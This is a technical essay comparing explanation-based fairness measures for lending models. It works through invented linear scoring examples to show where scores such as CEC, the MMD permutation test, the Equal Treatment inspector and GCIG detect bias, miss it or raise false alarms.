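$$P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\mathrm{rel}} = x_{\mathrm{rel}}, A = a) = P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\mathrm{rel}} = x_{\mathrm{rel}}, A = b).$$

$E(X)$ is the explanation of the model's output for a person, and $X_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is the set of features relevant to the task, which excludes the protected attribute and its proxies. Among people with the same relevant features, explanations should have the same distribution in both groups. The condition allows explanations to vary among these people, as long as group membership does not predict how they vary. Real datasets rarely contain many people with identical relevant features, so auditors have to approximate the condition.

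Wang and colleagues do so with a measure they call $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$, for group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations. They find 100 matched pairs, explain all 200 people with SHAP, and put the explanations into two sets, one for each group. They then measure how far apart the sets are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This relies on a kernel, a function that gives two explanations a similarity of 1 if they are identical and a value closer to 0 the further apart they are. Writing $k$ for the kernel, $e$ and $e'$ for explanations from the first set, and $u$ and $u'$ for explanations from the second,

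$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(e, e')] + \mathbb{E}[k(u, u')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(e, u)].$$

If the two sets come from the same distribution, men's explanations resemble women's as much as they resemble other men's, and the terms cancel. If the explanations for men and women are distributed differently, similarity is higher within the sets than between them, and the MMD is positive. The MMD can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in averages. For example, if income counts either very heavily or hardly at all for women, but moderately for all men, the average attributions may be equal but the MMD will not be zero.

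Wang and colleagues score the difference with a permutation test on the MMD, rather than with the MMD itself. They pool the 200 explanations, split them at random into two new sets of 100, recalculate the MMD, and repeat this many times. The $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$ score is the test's p-value, which is the share of random splits that produce an MMD at least as large as that of the original two sets. It runs from 0 to 1, and high values are good. They call a model procedurally fair if the score is above 0.05 and unfair otherwise.

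The matching decides who enters the two sets, but the calculation then ignores who was matched with whom. Suppose one man has attributions of (2, 1) and his partner has (1, 2), while a second man has (1, 2) and his partner has (2, 1). Both pairs have a CEC score of 0.32, but each group's set contains one (2, 1) and one (1, 2), so the test finds no difference. The test is therefore weaker than Wang and colleagues' own definition of procedural fairness, which this example violates. It should still detect bias that runs in a consistent direction, which is probably what most auditors care about.

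They also run the same test on each feature separately and label it unfair if its p-value is at or below 0.05. This helps locate a problem, but testing more features produces more false alarms. With 36 features, as in one of their datasets, ordinary tests at this level would wrongly flag about two in a perfectly fair model, unless the auditor corrected for the number of tests.

### Why a p-value is not a size

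A p-value answers a narrow question: how often would random relabelling produce a difference this large? The answer depends on the size of the difference and on the amount of data. A simpler test than the MMD makes this easy to see. Suppose the average attribution to income differs between men and women by a fifth of a standard deviation, and an auditor compares the two averages with a standard test. If the sample shows exactly this difference, the p-values are as follows:

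| People in each group | p-value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.002 |

The model and the size of its bias are the same in every row. At a cut-off of 0.05, the model passes with 10 or 100 people in each group and fails with 500. A lender who wanted to pass could test fewer pairs.

Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 500 pairs. The score stayed fairly stable on models they had built to be fair, but on models built to be unfair it detected the problem only as the number of pairs grew, and then levelled off. They chose 100 pairs to limit computing time, though they say using the whole dataset would be ideal. That would make the test more sensitive, but with tens of thousands of people even a trivial difference could produce a p-value near zero.

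They also present the score as a measure of how unfair a model is, because it fell steadily as they increased the weight of the protected attribute in a simple model. This is reasonable within one dataset if the number of pairs is held constant. But the score can't be compared between datasets, and it stops distinguishing between models once the p-value reaches zero, since two models that both score 0.000 could be unfair to very different extents.

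The matching also makes the p-values harder to interpret. When two random samples come from the same distribution, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Wang and colleagues' fair models averaged above 0.9 on eight of nine datasets, probably because matching makes the two sets more alike than random halves of the pool would be. At a 0.05 cut-off, fewer fair models will therefore fail by chance than the usual one in twenty, but the test will also miss some moderate bias that a test designed for matched pairs would catch.

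A pass is weak evidence of fairness, because it means only that the test did not find a difference. An auditor who wants to show that a model is fair could first decide how large a difference is tolerable, then test whether the actual difference is smaller. Reporting the difference with a confidence interval would also help, preferably in units a lender can interpret, such as points of credit score per feature.

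### Guessing the group from the explanation

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, do without pairs. They say that a model gives equal treatment if its explanations are statistically independent of group membership:

$$S(f, X) \perp Z,$$

where $S(f, X)$ is the list of Shapley values for the model $f$, and $Z$ is the protected attribute. If this holds, nobody could guess a person's group from their explanation. To test it, they train a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to make that guess:

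1. Train the lending model on one third of the data, unless it already exists.
2. Calculate Shapley values for everyone in the second third, leaving out any attribution to the protected attribute itself.
3. Train the inspector, for example a logistic regression, to predict each person's group from these values.
4. Measure how well the inspector does on the last third.

The score is the inspector's AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that, given a randomly chosen woman and man, the inspector rates the woman as more likely to be a woman, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that the explanations separate the groups perfectly. Mougan and colleagues then use the Brunner–Munzel test, which compares two samples without assuming that they have the same shape, to check whether the AUC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would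 explain. The AUC measures the size of the difference, so a larger sample does not in itself push the score towards failure, although more data can make the inspector more accurate. If the inspector is a linear model, its coefficients also indicate which features distinguish the groups.

A weak inspector can miss a real difference. A logistic regression relies on features whose attributions tend to be higher in one group. If income attributions were extreme in both directions for women and moderate for men, the regression might do no better than chance, while a more flexible inspector would tell the groups apart. An AUC of 0.5 therefore shows only that the inspector used could not separate the groups.

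More importantly, Mougan and colleagues compare all men with all women, while the pairwise measures compare only those with similar finances. In the invented example from the previous section, the lender was group-blind, but men in the data earned more and had been in their jobs for longer. Their attributions for income and years in the job would be higher too, and an inspector could use this to reach an AUC of about 0.8. Yet any man and woman with the same income and years in the job would have identical explanations.

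Mougan and colleagues want to catch this, since any feature on which the groups differ can act as a proxy. They also point out that their test depends on the model and not just the data. If the groups differ on a feature that the model ignores, its attribution is zero for everyone, so it cannot help the inspector tell the groups apart. Antonio Ferrara, a co-author, goes further in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), writing that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats the groups differently. This is true only if "differently" includes applying one formula to groups with different incomes. To find out whether the lender applies different standards to the two groups, an auditor needs to compare similar people.

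### One person against two baselines

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, take yet another approach and explain the same person twice. Their measure, Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG), compares an applicant who repaid first with the average man who repaid and then with the average woman who repaid. With two groups, the disparity for a person $x$ with label $y$ is

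$$V(x; y) \propto \left\lVert \widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}(x; b_{y,0}) - \widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}(x; b_{y,1}) \right\rVert_2,$$

where $b_{y,0}$ and $b_{y,1}$ are the averages for the two groups among people with label $y$, and the tilde means that the attributions have been scaled to a standard size. A score of 0 means that changing the reference group leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged.

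The paper is inconsistent about the scaling. The text divides each list by its Euclidean length, as CEC does, while the published algorithm divides it by the sum of its absolute values. For attributions of (2, 1) and (1, 2), the distance is 0.63 under the first rule and 0.47 under the second. Anyone comparing results with the published ones needs to know which rule produced them.

GCIG also does deliberately what the shared-baseline rule forbids. Take the applicant who earns \$60,000 and the model that gives everyone one point per thousand dollars. Against a group average of \$50,000, income contributes 10 points, and against an average of \$55,000 it contributes 5. The model has not changed, and neither has the person. For any linear model, the difference in the unscaled attribution to feature $k$ is

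$$w_k (b_{y,1,k} - b_{y,0,k}),$$

which is the feature's weight times the difference between the group averages. The applicant's own income drops out entirely. When Popoola and Sheppard argue for a shared baseline in their work on CEC, they call this same term spurious, because it reflects how the groups differ and not how the model discriminates. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard present it as what GCIG amounts to in the linear case, and as a description of what fairness demands of a model's weights.

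Both arguments can be right if the measures have different purposes. A low GCIG score usually means that the model relies little on features whose averages differ between men and women with the same label. This may be worth knowing when those features are proxies. But a group-blind model that uses income can also get a high score, so a high score is not evidence that the model reasons differently about men and women. In this respect GCIG is closer to the Equal Treatment inspector than to CEC, although its formula resembles CEC's.

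### Whether explanations are equally accurate

Some researchers use "explanation fairness" in a different sense, to mean that explanations are equally good for each group. One common measure of quality is fidelity, or how closely an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour. An auditor can check, for instance, how often the predictions of LIME's simple model match those of the original model. If they match 95 per cent of the time for men and 85 per cent for women, the fidelity gap is 10 percentage points.

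Zhao, Wang and Derr proposed two measures of this kind in 2023. According to Popoola and Sheppard, one compares the groups' average explanation quality, and the other compares the proportion of people in each group whose explanations count as good. The survey treats both as partial versions of the same condition as CEC and EDiff. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two measures from CEC and EDiff, arguing that the two concern the fairness of the explanations rather than of the model's decision process.

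Wang and colleagues have the stronger argument, because either problem can occur without the other. For the bank with two linear formulas, the explanations are perfectly accurate for everyone, so there is no quality gap, but they differ between men and women. Conversely, a group-blind lender might use a formula that is nearly linear at high incomes and sharply curved at low ones. If more women have low incomes, LIME will describe the model less accurately for women.

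Auditors still need to check the quality of the explanations, because poor ones can distort the other scores. If attributions are less accurate for women, part of the divergence between the explanations for a man and a woman will come from the explanation method. Popoola and Sheppard say in their survey that minorities are particularly at risk of this, because methods such as LIME and SHAP approximate a model less faithfully where data are sparse.

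### The measures side by side

A score of 0.3 means something different on each of these measures, and no formula converts one into another.

| Measure | What it compares | Unit | Keeps the pairing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEC | Directions of two people's attributions | Half the distance between unit-length lists, from 0 (same) to 1 (opposite) | Yes |
| EDiff | Sizes of two attributions for each feature, before and after an exact flip | Units of the model's output, from 0 (same) with no fixed maximum | Yes |
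| $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$ | Two sets of attributions from matched people | p-value, from 0 to 1, with 0.05 or below counting as unfair | No, it uses matching only to choose the people |
| Equal Treatment inspector | Attributions of everyone in each group | AUC, from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (groups fully separable) | No pairs |
| GCIG | One person's attributions from two group baselines | Distance between rescaled lists, from 0 (same) | No pairs |
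| Quality gaps | Accuracy of explanations in each group | Difference in the chosen quality score, with 0 meaning equal quality | No pairs |

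## What mathematics says a score can and cannot show

Algebra can settle some questions about these scores before anyone collects data. The small lending model is enough for most of them:

$$\text{score} = 2i + h,$$

where $i$ is income and $h$ is credit history. Some variants add sex, $a$, which is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. Unless stated otherwise, the baseline is zero on every input, and the attributions are integrated gradients, listed in the order income, credit history, sex. The worked numbers on invented models are new calculations, not results from the papers. An invented model can prove that a measure sometimes fails, but not how often it fails with real lenders.

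### When two explanations match exactly

Suppose an auditor explains a man $x$ and a woman $\tilde{x}$ from the same baseline. By completeness, each person's attributions add up to their output minus the baseline's output. Subtracting one sum from the other removes the baseline's output:

$$F(x) - F(\tilde{x}) = \sum_k \left[ \phi_k(x) - \phi_k(\tilde{x}) \right].$$

If every attribution is equal across the pair, the right-hand side is zero, so the outputs are equal. "Same reasoning, different score" is therefore impossible with raw attributions and can arise only after rescaling, as when CEC divides each list by its length. An auditor who seems to find it in raw attributions has probably left out a feature or used two baselines.

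The guarantee covers only the output that the auditor explained. Suppose a man and a woman both score 3 with identical attributions, but the lender approves men above 2.5 and women above 3.5. The man gets the loan and the woman does not. Some fairness methods set separate thresholds to equalise error rates, and an auditor of such a system has to examine the thresholds as well as the score.

Mougan and colleagues prove a version for whole groups. If the complete list of Shapley values is statistically independent of group membership, then so is the model's output, which means the model satisfies demographic parity. This follows because the output is the sum of those values plus a constant, so it contains no information about group membership that the list lacks.

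However, their inspector sees the list without the attribution to the protected attribute. If income and credit history have the same distribution among men and women, the inspector of the model $2i + h - a$ cannot predict sex from the remaining attributions better than chance. Its AUC is 0.5, yet women score a point less on average. The theorem is correct, but a pass on the shortened list does not establish demographic parity for a model that takes the protected attribute as an input.

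### A difference in weights that the score detects

The bank that scores men by $2i + h$ and women by $i + 2h$ can write both formulas as one:

$$\text{score} = 2i + h + a(h - i).$$

A man and a woman at (1, 1) both score 3. His attributions are (2, 1, 0). For her, the path from the baseline also raises $a$ from 0 to 1, so the weight on income falls from 2 to 1 and the weight on credit history rises from 1 to 2. Both weights average 1.5, so her attributions are (1.5, 1.5, 0), and the CEC score is 0.160. Here the explanations reveal a difference that comparing the pair's outputs would miss.

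The score is half the 0.32 that the same bank got when each person's attributions came only from their own formula. A shared baseline must have a single value for sex, so the path to one or both people passes through a blend of the two formulas. Setting that value to 1 also gives 0.160, and setting it to 0.5 gives 0.164. Shapley values measured from (0, 0, 0) produce the same lists as integrated gradients, so switching to them does not change the score.

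An auditor could also find this bias without explanations, by trying other applicants. Flipping the entry for sex changes the score by $h - i$, which is zero only when $h = i$. If flipping sex left the output unchanged for every possible applicant, the formulas for men and women would be identical, with no difference in weights to find. A thorough comparison of outputs can therefore, in principle, detect every dependence on sex when the flips are exact. Explanations may reveal the dependence from fewer applicants, and they point to the features involved.

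Integrated gradients can also report a difference that does not exist. Consider

$$\text{score} = i + h + 4a(1 - a)(i - h).$$

The last term is zero when $a$ is 0 or 1, so a real man and woman with the same finances always get the same score. But the path to a woman's record passes through values of $a$ between 0 and 1, where the term is not zero. At (1, 1), the man's attributions are (1, 1, 0), the woman's are about (1.67, 0.33, 0), and the CEC score is 0.29. A neural network trained on records coded only 0 or 1 has no training data at 0.5, so something like this could happen by accident. Shapley values from a single reference person avoid the problem because they only set sex to 0 or 1.

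### Penalties and corrections

Now suppose the lender gives everyone the same weights but takes a point off every woman's score:

$$\text{score} = 2i + h - a.$$

For an exact flip at (1, 1), the outputs are 3 and 2 and the attributions are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, −1). The whole penalty is in the attribution to sex. CEC is 0.209 when the auditor compares all three attributions, but 0 when the auditor compares only those for income and credit history, because they are identical.

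This mistake is easy to make because comparing how a model treats the legitimate features, without sex, sounds reasonable. Adding up the woman's listed attributions would expose it. Income and credit history contribute 3 points, but her output is only 2 points above the baseline's, so 1 point is unaccounted for.

A lender that halves every woman's score gets the same CEC results. The woman's attributions become (1.5, 0.75, −0.75), which point in the same direction as (2, 1, −1), so CEC is again 0 when sex is excluded and 0.209 when it is included. CEC also rises more and more slowly as a penalty grows, even though the gap between the outputs keeps growing. A ten-point penalty gives a CEC of 0.63, and no penalty of this kind can give more than 0.71, because the woman's attribution vector can only approach a right angle to the man's.

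A negative attribution to a protected attribute need not be a penalty at all. In Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, members of one racial group like red cars more but drive no more aggressively. Let $u$ be aggression and $a$ be 1 for members of that group, and suppose redness is $r = u + a$. The insurer can recover aggression exactly by charging

$$\text{price} = r - a = u.$$

Subtracting $a$ removes a bias that pricing on colour alone would create. But an exact flip at $r = 1$ changes the price by a full point, and the CEC score, with race included, is 0.38. A causal pair changes the car's colour along with race. The two prices are equal, as counterfactual fairness requires, but the attributions to redness and race are (1, 0) for one price and (2, −1) for the other. The CEC score is then 0.23, and with a cut-off below 0.23, the four-regime table would label the insurer as having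 hidden bias even though it is fair by the causal definition.

Statisticians call a variable like race in this formula a suppressor. It has no association with what the model predicts, and it helps only by cancelling a distortion in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all give non-zero importance to suppressors. This is defensible, since the model does use the variable. But an auditor who reads the attribution as a sign that race predicts accidents, or that the insurer penalises it, will be wrong.

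### Proxies

Exact flips miss bias that works through a proxy, and the size of the bias makes no difference. Let $p$ be 1 for an applicant from a postcode where mostly black families live, and 0 otherwise, and suppose the lender uses

$$\text{score} = 2i + h - 5p.$$

Race is not an input, so CEC and EDiff are both zero for an exact flip, and would be even if the penalty were 500 points. A pair with different postcodes can reveal the penalty. For two people who both have values of (1, 1) for income and credit history, the attributions for income, credit history and postcode would be (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, −5), which gives a CEC score of 0.54.

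A protected attribute can get zero attribution even when the model's output statistically depends on it. Mougan and colleagues prove that zero attribution does imply independence for a linear model whose features are all independent of one another. They then give an example where the features are dependent. A feature $X_1$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, the protected attribute is $Z = X_1^2$, and the model uses only $X_1$. People with $Z = 1$ get outputs one unit either side of the centre, and people with $Z = 4$ get outputs two units either side. A person's group can therefore be worked out from their output, although the attribution to $Z$ is zero for everybody.

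That holds for both common versions of Shapley values. One version fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, so an unused feature always gets zero. The other accounts for correlations and can give an unused feature a nonzero value, but here the positive and negative values of $X_1$ cancel within each group. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the example and concludes that the protected attribute's Shapley values alone cannot prove demographic parity.

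Auditors therefore need a separate way to find proxies. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and in quantitative reviews they look for features that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic. The paper says the best way to measure that relationship remains unclear. It proposes a single criterion meant to work for different types of feature, relationships of any shape and rare groups. It also proposes a way to weaken a proxy without removing the feature.

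Attributions are a poor tool for choosing between a proxy and a legitimate feature that closely tracks it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features that closely track each other can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### False alarms between similar people

Matched pairs can also produce the opposite error. The model $2i + h$ ignores group, so an ideal measure of unequal weighting would always return zero for it. But for a man at (0.2, 0.1) and a woman at (0.1, 0.2), the attributions are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2), and the CEC score is 0.267, well above the 0.160 for the bank that used two formulas.

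A closer match does not necessarily help. The table compares this pair with a second pair, in which every value is a tenth as large, and a third, which is the same distance apart but further from the baseline.

| Man | Woman | Distance apart | CEC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.267 |
| (0.02, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.02) | 0.014 | 0.267 |
| (2.2, 2.1) | (2.1, 2.2) | 0.14 | 0.019 |

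Shrinking both people's values shortens the arrows without changing their direction, so the score would stay at 0.267 however close the two people came. It would change only once the arrows were so short that the tiny constant CEC adds to avoid dividing by zero noticeably affected the result.

The first two rows of the table contradict the claim by Popoola and Sheppard that an even-handed model's score is "bounded by match quality", if match quality means the distance between the two people. A correct bound has to include the lengths of the arrows. If $u$ and $v$ are the two lists of attributions, a standard inequality for vectors gives

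$$\Delta_{\mathrm{CEC}} \le \frac{\lVert u - v \rVert_2}{\lVert u \rVert_2 + \lVert v \rVert_2}.$$

For the pair in the first row, the right-hand side is 0.32. The bound is small only when the attributions differ by much less than their own size. For a linear model, that generally means the two people must be much closer to each other than either is to the baseline.

CEC's baseline is the average of people with the same group and label. When there are many features, most applicants are usually far from this average, because most people are unusual in some respect. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, a typical person's distance from the average is roughly the square root of the number of features, or about 3.9 for 15 features.

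Real matches can be almost that far apart. When Wang and colleagues looked for 100 matched pairs among 200 German borrowers, using a model with 15 features, the average distance within a pair was 2.77. Searching all 1,000 borrowers reduced it to 2.33. If a group-blind linear model weights all 15 features equally and both people in a pair are 3.9 from the baseline, those distances would give CEC scores of about 0.36 and 0.30. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that imperfect matching alone can produce a substantial score. CEC matches on fewer features, which leaves more room for the rest of the two records to differ.

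Wang and colleagues had built a model to be fair, and the closer matches also raised its score on their own measure from 0.525 to 0.708, where higher is better. They attribute the 0.525 to the small dataset and say that poor matches make a fair model look less fair.

### What the CEC theorems prove

Popoola and Sheppard support their score with a theorem entitled "Baseline Consistency Isolates Discrimination". It assumes that the gradient for each non-protected feature is roughly constant along the paths from the shared baseline to both people. It then concludes that

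$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}_k(\tilde{x}; b) \approx (x_k - \tilde{x}_k) \left. \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} \right|_x.$$

The right-hand side contains a single weight and the difference between the two people's inputs. It has no term for a difference between the man's weight and the woman's, because the proof uses the gradient at $x$ for both of them. Both paths start at the same baseline, so the assumption that the gradient hardly changes along either path implies that it is nearly the same for both people. The theorem therefore assumes that the model gives the two people equal weights, which is what an audit is supposed to check.

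That assumption fails for the bank with two formulas. The man and woman at (1, 1) have the same income, so the theorem's formula gives no difference between their income attributions, but the actual difference is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The theorem's formula is wrong here because the weight on income changes along the woman's path, which is how this model discriminates.

The theorem gives a good reason to use a shared baseline when a model's weights are nearly constant, but it does not show that the remaining difference is discrimination.

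The paper also includes a proposition on sensitivity, which states that if the gradient for some feature differs between the two people, the CEC score is positive for "generic" models, meaning all but a vanishingly small set of parameter values. According to the proof, two lists of attributions have the same direction only if all their ratios agree, which would take a coincidence among the parameters.

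The same reasoning applies to fair models. For the group-blind lender, the attributions $(2i, h)$ of two applicants have the same direction only if their incomes and credit histories are in the same proportion, which would also be a coincidence. Almost every pair of different people therefore gets a positive score whether or not the model discriminates, so a positive score by itself doesn't show discrimination.

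The proposition's premise can also hold without discrimination. Suppose a lender gives everyone points equal to the square root of their income, so that extra income adds fewer points for richer applicants. A man and a woman with slightly different incomes then have different gradients, although sex plays no part in the scoring.

Some of the exceptions that the proposition dismisses are also natural. Suppose a bank scores men by $2i + h$ and gives women exactly half of that. It weighs both features differently for the two sexes, yet CEC is zero when the auditor leaves sex out of the list. Randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of producing exactly this model, but a prejudiced manager could produce it by deciding to halve every woman's score. After the proof, Popoola and Sheppard write that these properties ensure that CEC "reliably detects" discrimination whenever a model weighs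 features differently for different groups. The proposition is too weak to support that claim, since a positive score may be tiny and fair models get positive scores too.

### Tests that compare whole groups

A simple lending rule can produce the kind of swapped attributions that the MMD test misses. A bank could use $2i + h$ to score men who own their homes and women who rent, and $i + 2h$ to score men who rent and women who own. If half the men and half the women rent, and everyone has $i = h = 1$, then everyone scores 3. If each person's attributions come from their own formula, half the men have (2, 1) and half have (1, 2), and the same is true of the women.

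Changing any applicant's sex would switch the formula and produce a CEC score of 0.32. But the two groups have identical distributions of explanations, so the MMD is zero. The Equal Treatment inspector also cannot tell the groups apart, and a more flexible inspector would not help, because Mougan and colleagues prove that every classifier has an AUC of 0.5 when explanations are independent of group. The bank meets their definition of equal treatment. Among homeowners alone, however, every man has the explanation (2, 1) and every woman has (1, 2), so an inspector could separate them perfectly. This is a good reason to repeat a group test within important subgroups, although the number of subgroups soon becomes large.

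Another example from Mougan and colleagues has the reverse problem. Their model outputs $x_1 + x_2$ for everyone. The two features average 2 and −2 in one group, and −2 and 2 in the other. The sums have the same distribution in both groups, so the outputs satisfy demographic parity. But when attributions are measured from the overall average of zero, a typical person's are (2, −2) in one group and (−2, 2) in the other, and an inspector could use them to tell the groups apart almost perfectly.

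Mougan and colleagues use the example to show that equal treatment, as they define it, is stricter than demographic parity. But in this example the inspector would be detecting a difference in the inputs, not in the weights.

### GCIG and differences in group averages

Popoola and Sheppard write that high values of GCIG, which explains one person against two group averages, "indicate group-dependent reasoning". The formula for unscaled attributions in a linear model already gives reason to doubt this interpretation, and an example with two invented lenders shows that it can also be wrong when the attributions are scaled.

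The first lender scores everyone with $2i + h$. The average man has an income of 0.5, the average woman has an income of 0, and both have a credit history of 0. For an applicant at (1, 1), the attributions are (1, 1) against the average man and (2, 1) against the average woman. When both attributions are scaled to length 1, they are 0.32 apart.

The other lender is the bank with separate formulas for men and women, in a town where both groups average zero on both features. For a man at (1, 1), the attributions are (2, 1, 0) against the average man and (1.5, 1.5, 0) against the average woman. Since (1.5, 1.5) points in the same direction as (1, 1), the distance is again 0.32. Under the paper's other rule, which divides by the sum of absolute values, both lenders score 0.24. A GCIG score therefore cannot distinguish a lender with different standards for men and women from a group-blind lender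 in a place where men earn more.

The score also depends on who applies. With the group-blind lender, an applicant at (10, 10) has attributions of (19, 10) and (20, 10), which are 0.02 apart after scaling to length 1. The gap between the group averages is still half a point, but it changes the scaled attributions less when an applicant is so far from both averages. A change in a bank's applicants could therefore cause its GCIG score to fall from one year to the next.

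### The limits of any complete and linear attribution

These examples all concern particular measures and models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler functions, the model's attributions are the sums of those functions' attributions. For moderately rich classes of model, a condition neural networks easily meet, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

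The behaviour in question might be whether a small rise in income would raise an applicant's score. Suppose an auditor uses the attributions to answer yes or no. The test's sensitivity is how reliably it says yes when the answer is yes, and its specificity is how reliably it says no when the answer is no. The theorem gives

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignored the attributions and said yes at random 70 per cent of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. The result concerns what a test can guarantee across all the models in the class. It does not mean that attributions mislead on every network, and a test could still do well on the models that lenders train.

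A complete attribution must account for the whole change in output between the baseline and the applicant, but models that behave differently between those two points can produce the same total. One model's output might rise steadily with income, while another's rises past its final value and then falls back to it. Linear models are an exception because their output changes at a constant rate with each feature. The attribution for feature $k$ is $w_k(x_k - b_k)$, so anyone who knows the applicant's and baseline's values for that feature can calculate the weight $w_k$, provided the values differ.

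Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions, and does not mention fairness or pairs. But it is possible to build a pair with the same weakness:

$$\text{score} = i + h - a \sin(\pi i).$$

A man's score rises steadily with income, while a woman's moves in waves around his. At an income of 2 and a credit history of 1, the wave is at zero and both score 3. The parts of the wave above and below zero also cancel along the path from the baseline, so integrated gradients give both people attributions of (2, 1, 0). Shapley values measured from the same baseline are the same. CEC and EDiff are exactly zero for this pair, even when the attributions compared include sex.

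Yet the model treats the two people very differently. If each earned 0.1 more, his score would rise to 3.1 and hers would fall to 2.79. No comparison of the two lists could reveal this, because they are the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it repeatedly to find out. They say this can outperform many more complicated attribution methods. In this example, two extra runs are enough. The auditor raises the man's income by 0.1 in one run and the woman's by the same amount in the other, then compares the new scores. To do this, the auditor must be able to run the model on altered records and must know in advance to check the effect of extra income.

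## Experiments on models whose bias is known

When an audit of a real bank's model produces a high score, nobody can check the score, because nobody knows how biased the model is. Several researchers have therefore tested their measures on models or data where they added or excluded the bias themselves.

### Networks built to pass or fail

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, on $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$, their p-value for the difference between two sets of explanations. They used eight real datasets and one that they generated. The generated data contain 10,000 people, 6,000 of them in the advantaged group. Each person has two ordinary features $x_1$ and $x_2$, a group code $s$ (1 for advantaged, 0 for disadvantaged), and a proxy $p$ that equals the group code plus a little random noise. A person gets the favourable label when

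$$-0.2 + 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5s + 0.5p + \varepsilon \ge 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is more random noise. Membership of the advantaged group therefore adds half a point directly and about another half through the proxy.

For each dataset, they trained some neural networks to be fair and others to be unfair. The fair networks received only features with little connection to the protected attribute. In the generated data, these were $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the real data, they were features whose correlation with the attribute was below 0.10, or below 0.20 for two datasets where almost every feature correlated with race. The unfair networks received every feature. Four of the real datasets had only small gaps between the groups' success rates, so the researchers first resampled successful members of the advantaged group until the gap exceeded 10 percentage points.

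They then scored each network on 100 matched pairs and averaged over ten runs. A score of 0.05 or below counts as unfair.

| Dataset | People | Attribute | Built to be fair | Built to be unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Sex | 0.943 | 0.012 |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Sex | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Law students | 20,798 | Race | 0.990 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| German borrowers | 1,000 | Sex | 0.525 | 0.000 |
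| KDD census | 284,556 | Sex | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | Marital status | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | Sex | 0.993 | 0.000 |
| Generated | 10,000 | Group code | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Every average falls on the correct side of the cut-off, but the right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment is partly circular, since Wang and colleagues used explanations both to choose the unfair networks and to detect them. They accepted a network as unfair only if its SHAP values showed the protected attribute raising the output for one group and lowering it for the other. Ordinary training on the COMPAS and law-student data did not produce that pattern, so they changed the training objective to reward unequal outcomes slightly, and adjusted the size of the reward until the pattern appeared. The $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$ score compares lists of SHAP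 values that include the one for the protected attribute. If that value is positive for nearly all the men and negative for nearly all the women, almost any reasonable test will tell the two sets apart.

The fair networks were also easy cases. All of them were group-blind, and two people with similar inputs will usually get similar attributions from a single formula. For credit card default, the fair network used 22 of the 23 features, all except sex. A harder test would be a network that does not use sex but relies heavily on a proxy for it, which Wang and colleagues did not build.

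The generated data do test whether the method can locate a problem, because the researchers knew from the formula that the group code and the proxy were responsible for the bias. Testing each feature's attributions separately flagged exactly those two features in all ten runs. When the researchers removed both and retrained the network, its score rose to about 1.0 and its accuracy fell from 83.1 to 81.1 per cent. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because they measured it against labels that already contained the bias.

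### Setting the amount of bias by hand

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues avoids the circularity by setting the amount of bias in each model directly, without using any explanation. They fitted a logistic regression to the "fair" features plus the protected attribute, then replaced the fitted weight on the attribute with values that increased from zero in 50 steps. On all nine datasets, the score fell as the weight rose.

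For Adult, the largest weight was 0.4. After standardisation, the values for men and women are about two units apart, so at this weight the log-odds for a man and a woman who are otherwise identical differ by roughly 0.8. That is enough to raise a 50 per cent predicted chance of a high income to about 70 per cent. The experiment therefore covers moderate as well as extreme bias, which makes it the best evidence that $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$ works.

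But the bias is the simplest possible kind, a flat bonus for one group. An auditor could measure it exactly, without any explanations, by changing only the group in each input and comparing the model's outputs.

Wang and colleagues repeated the sweep with integrated gradients and with a simpler method that multiplies each gradient by the input. The scores from these two methods and SHAP had correlations close to 1.0, and the researchers conclude that the measure is robust to the choice of method. This conclusion is too strong to draw from logistic regression, because the scores can hardly differ when the formula is linear. They could differ more on neural networks. SHAP took 85 seconds on average, and the other two methods took about a quarter of a second.

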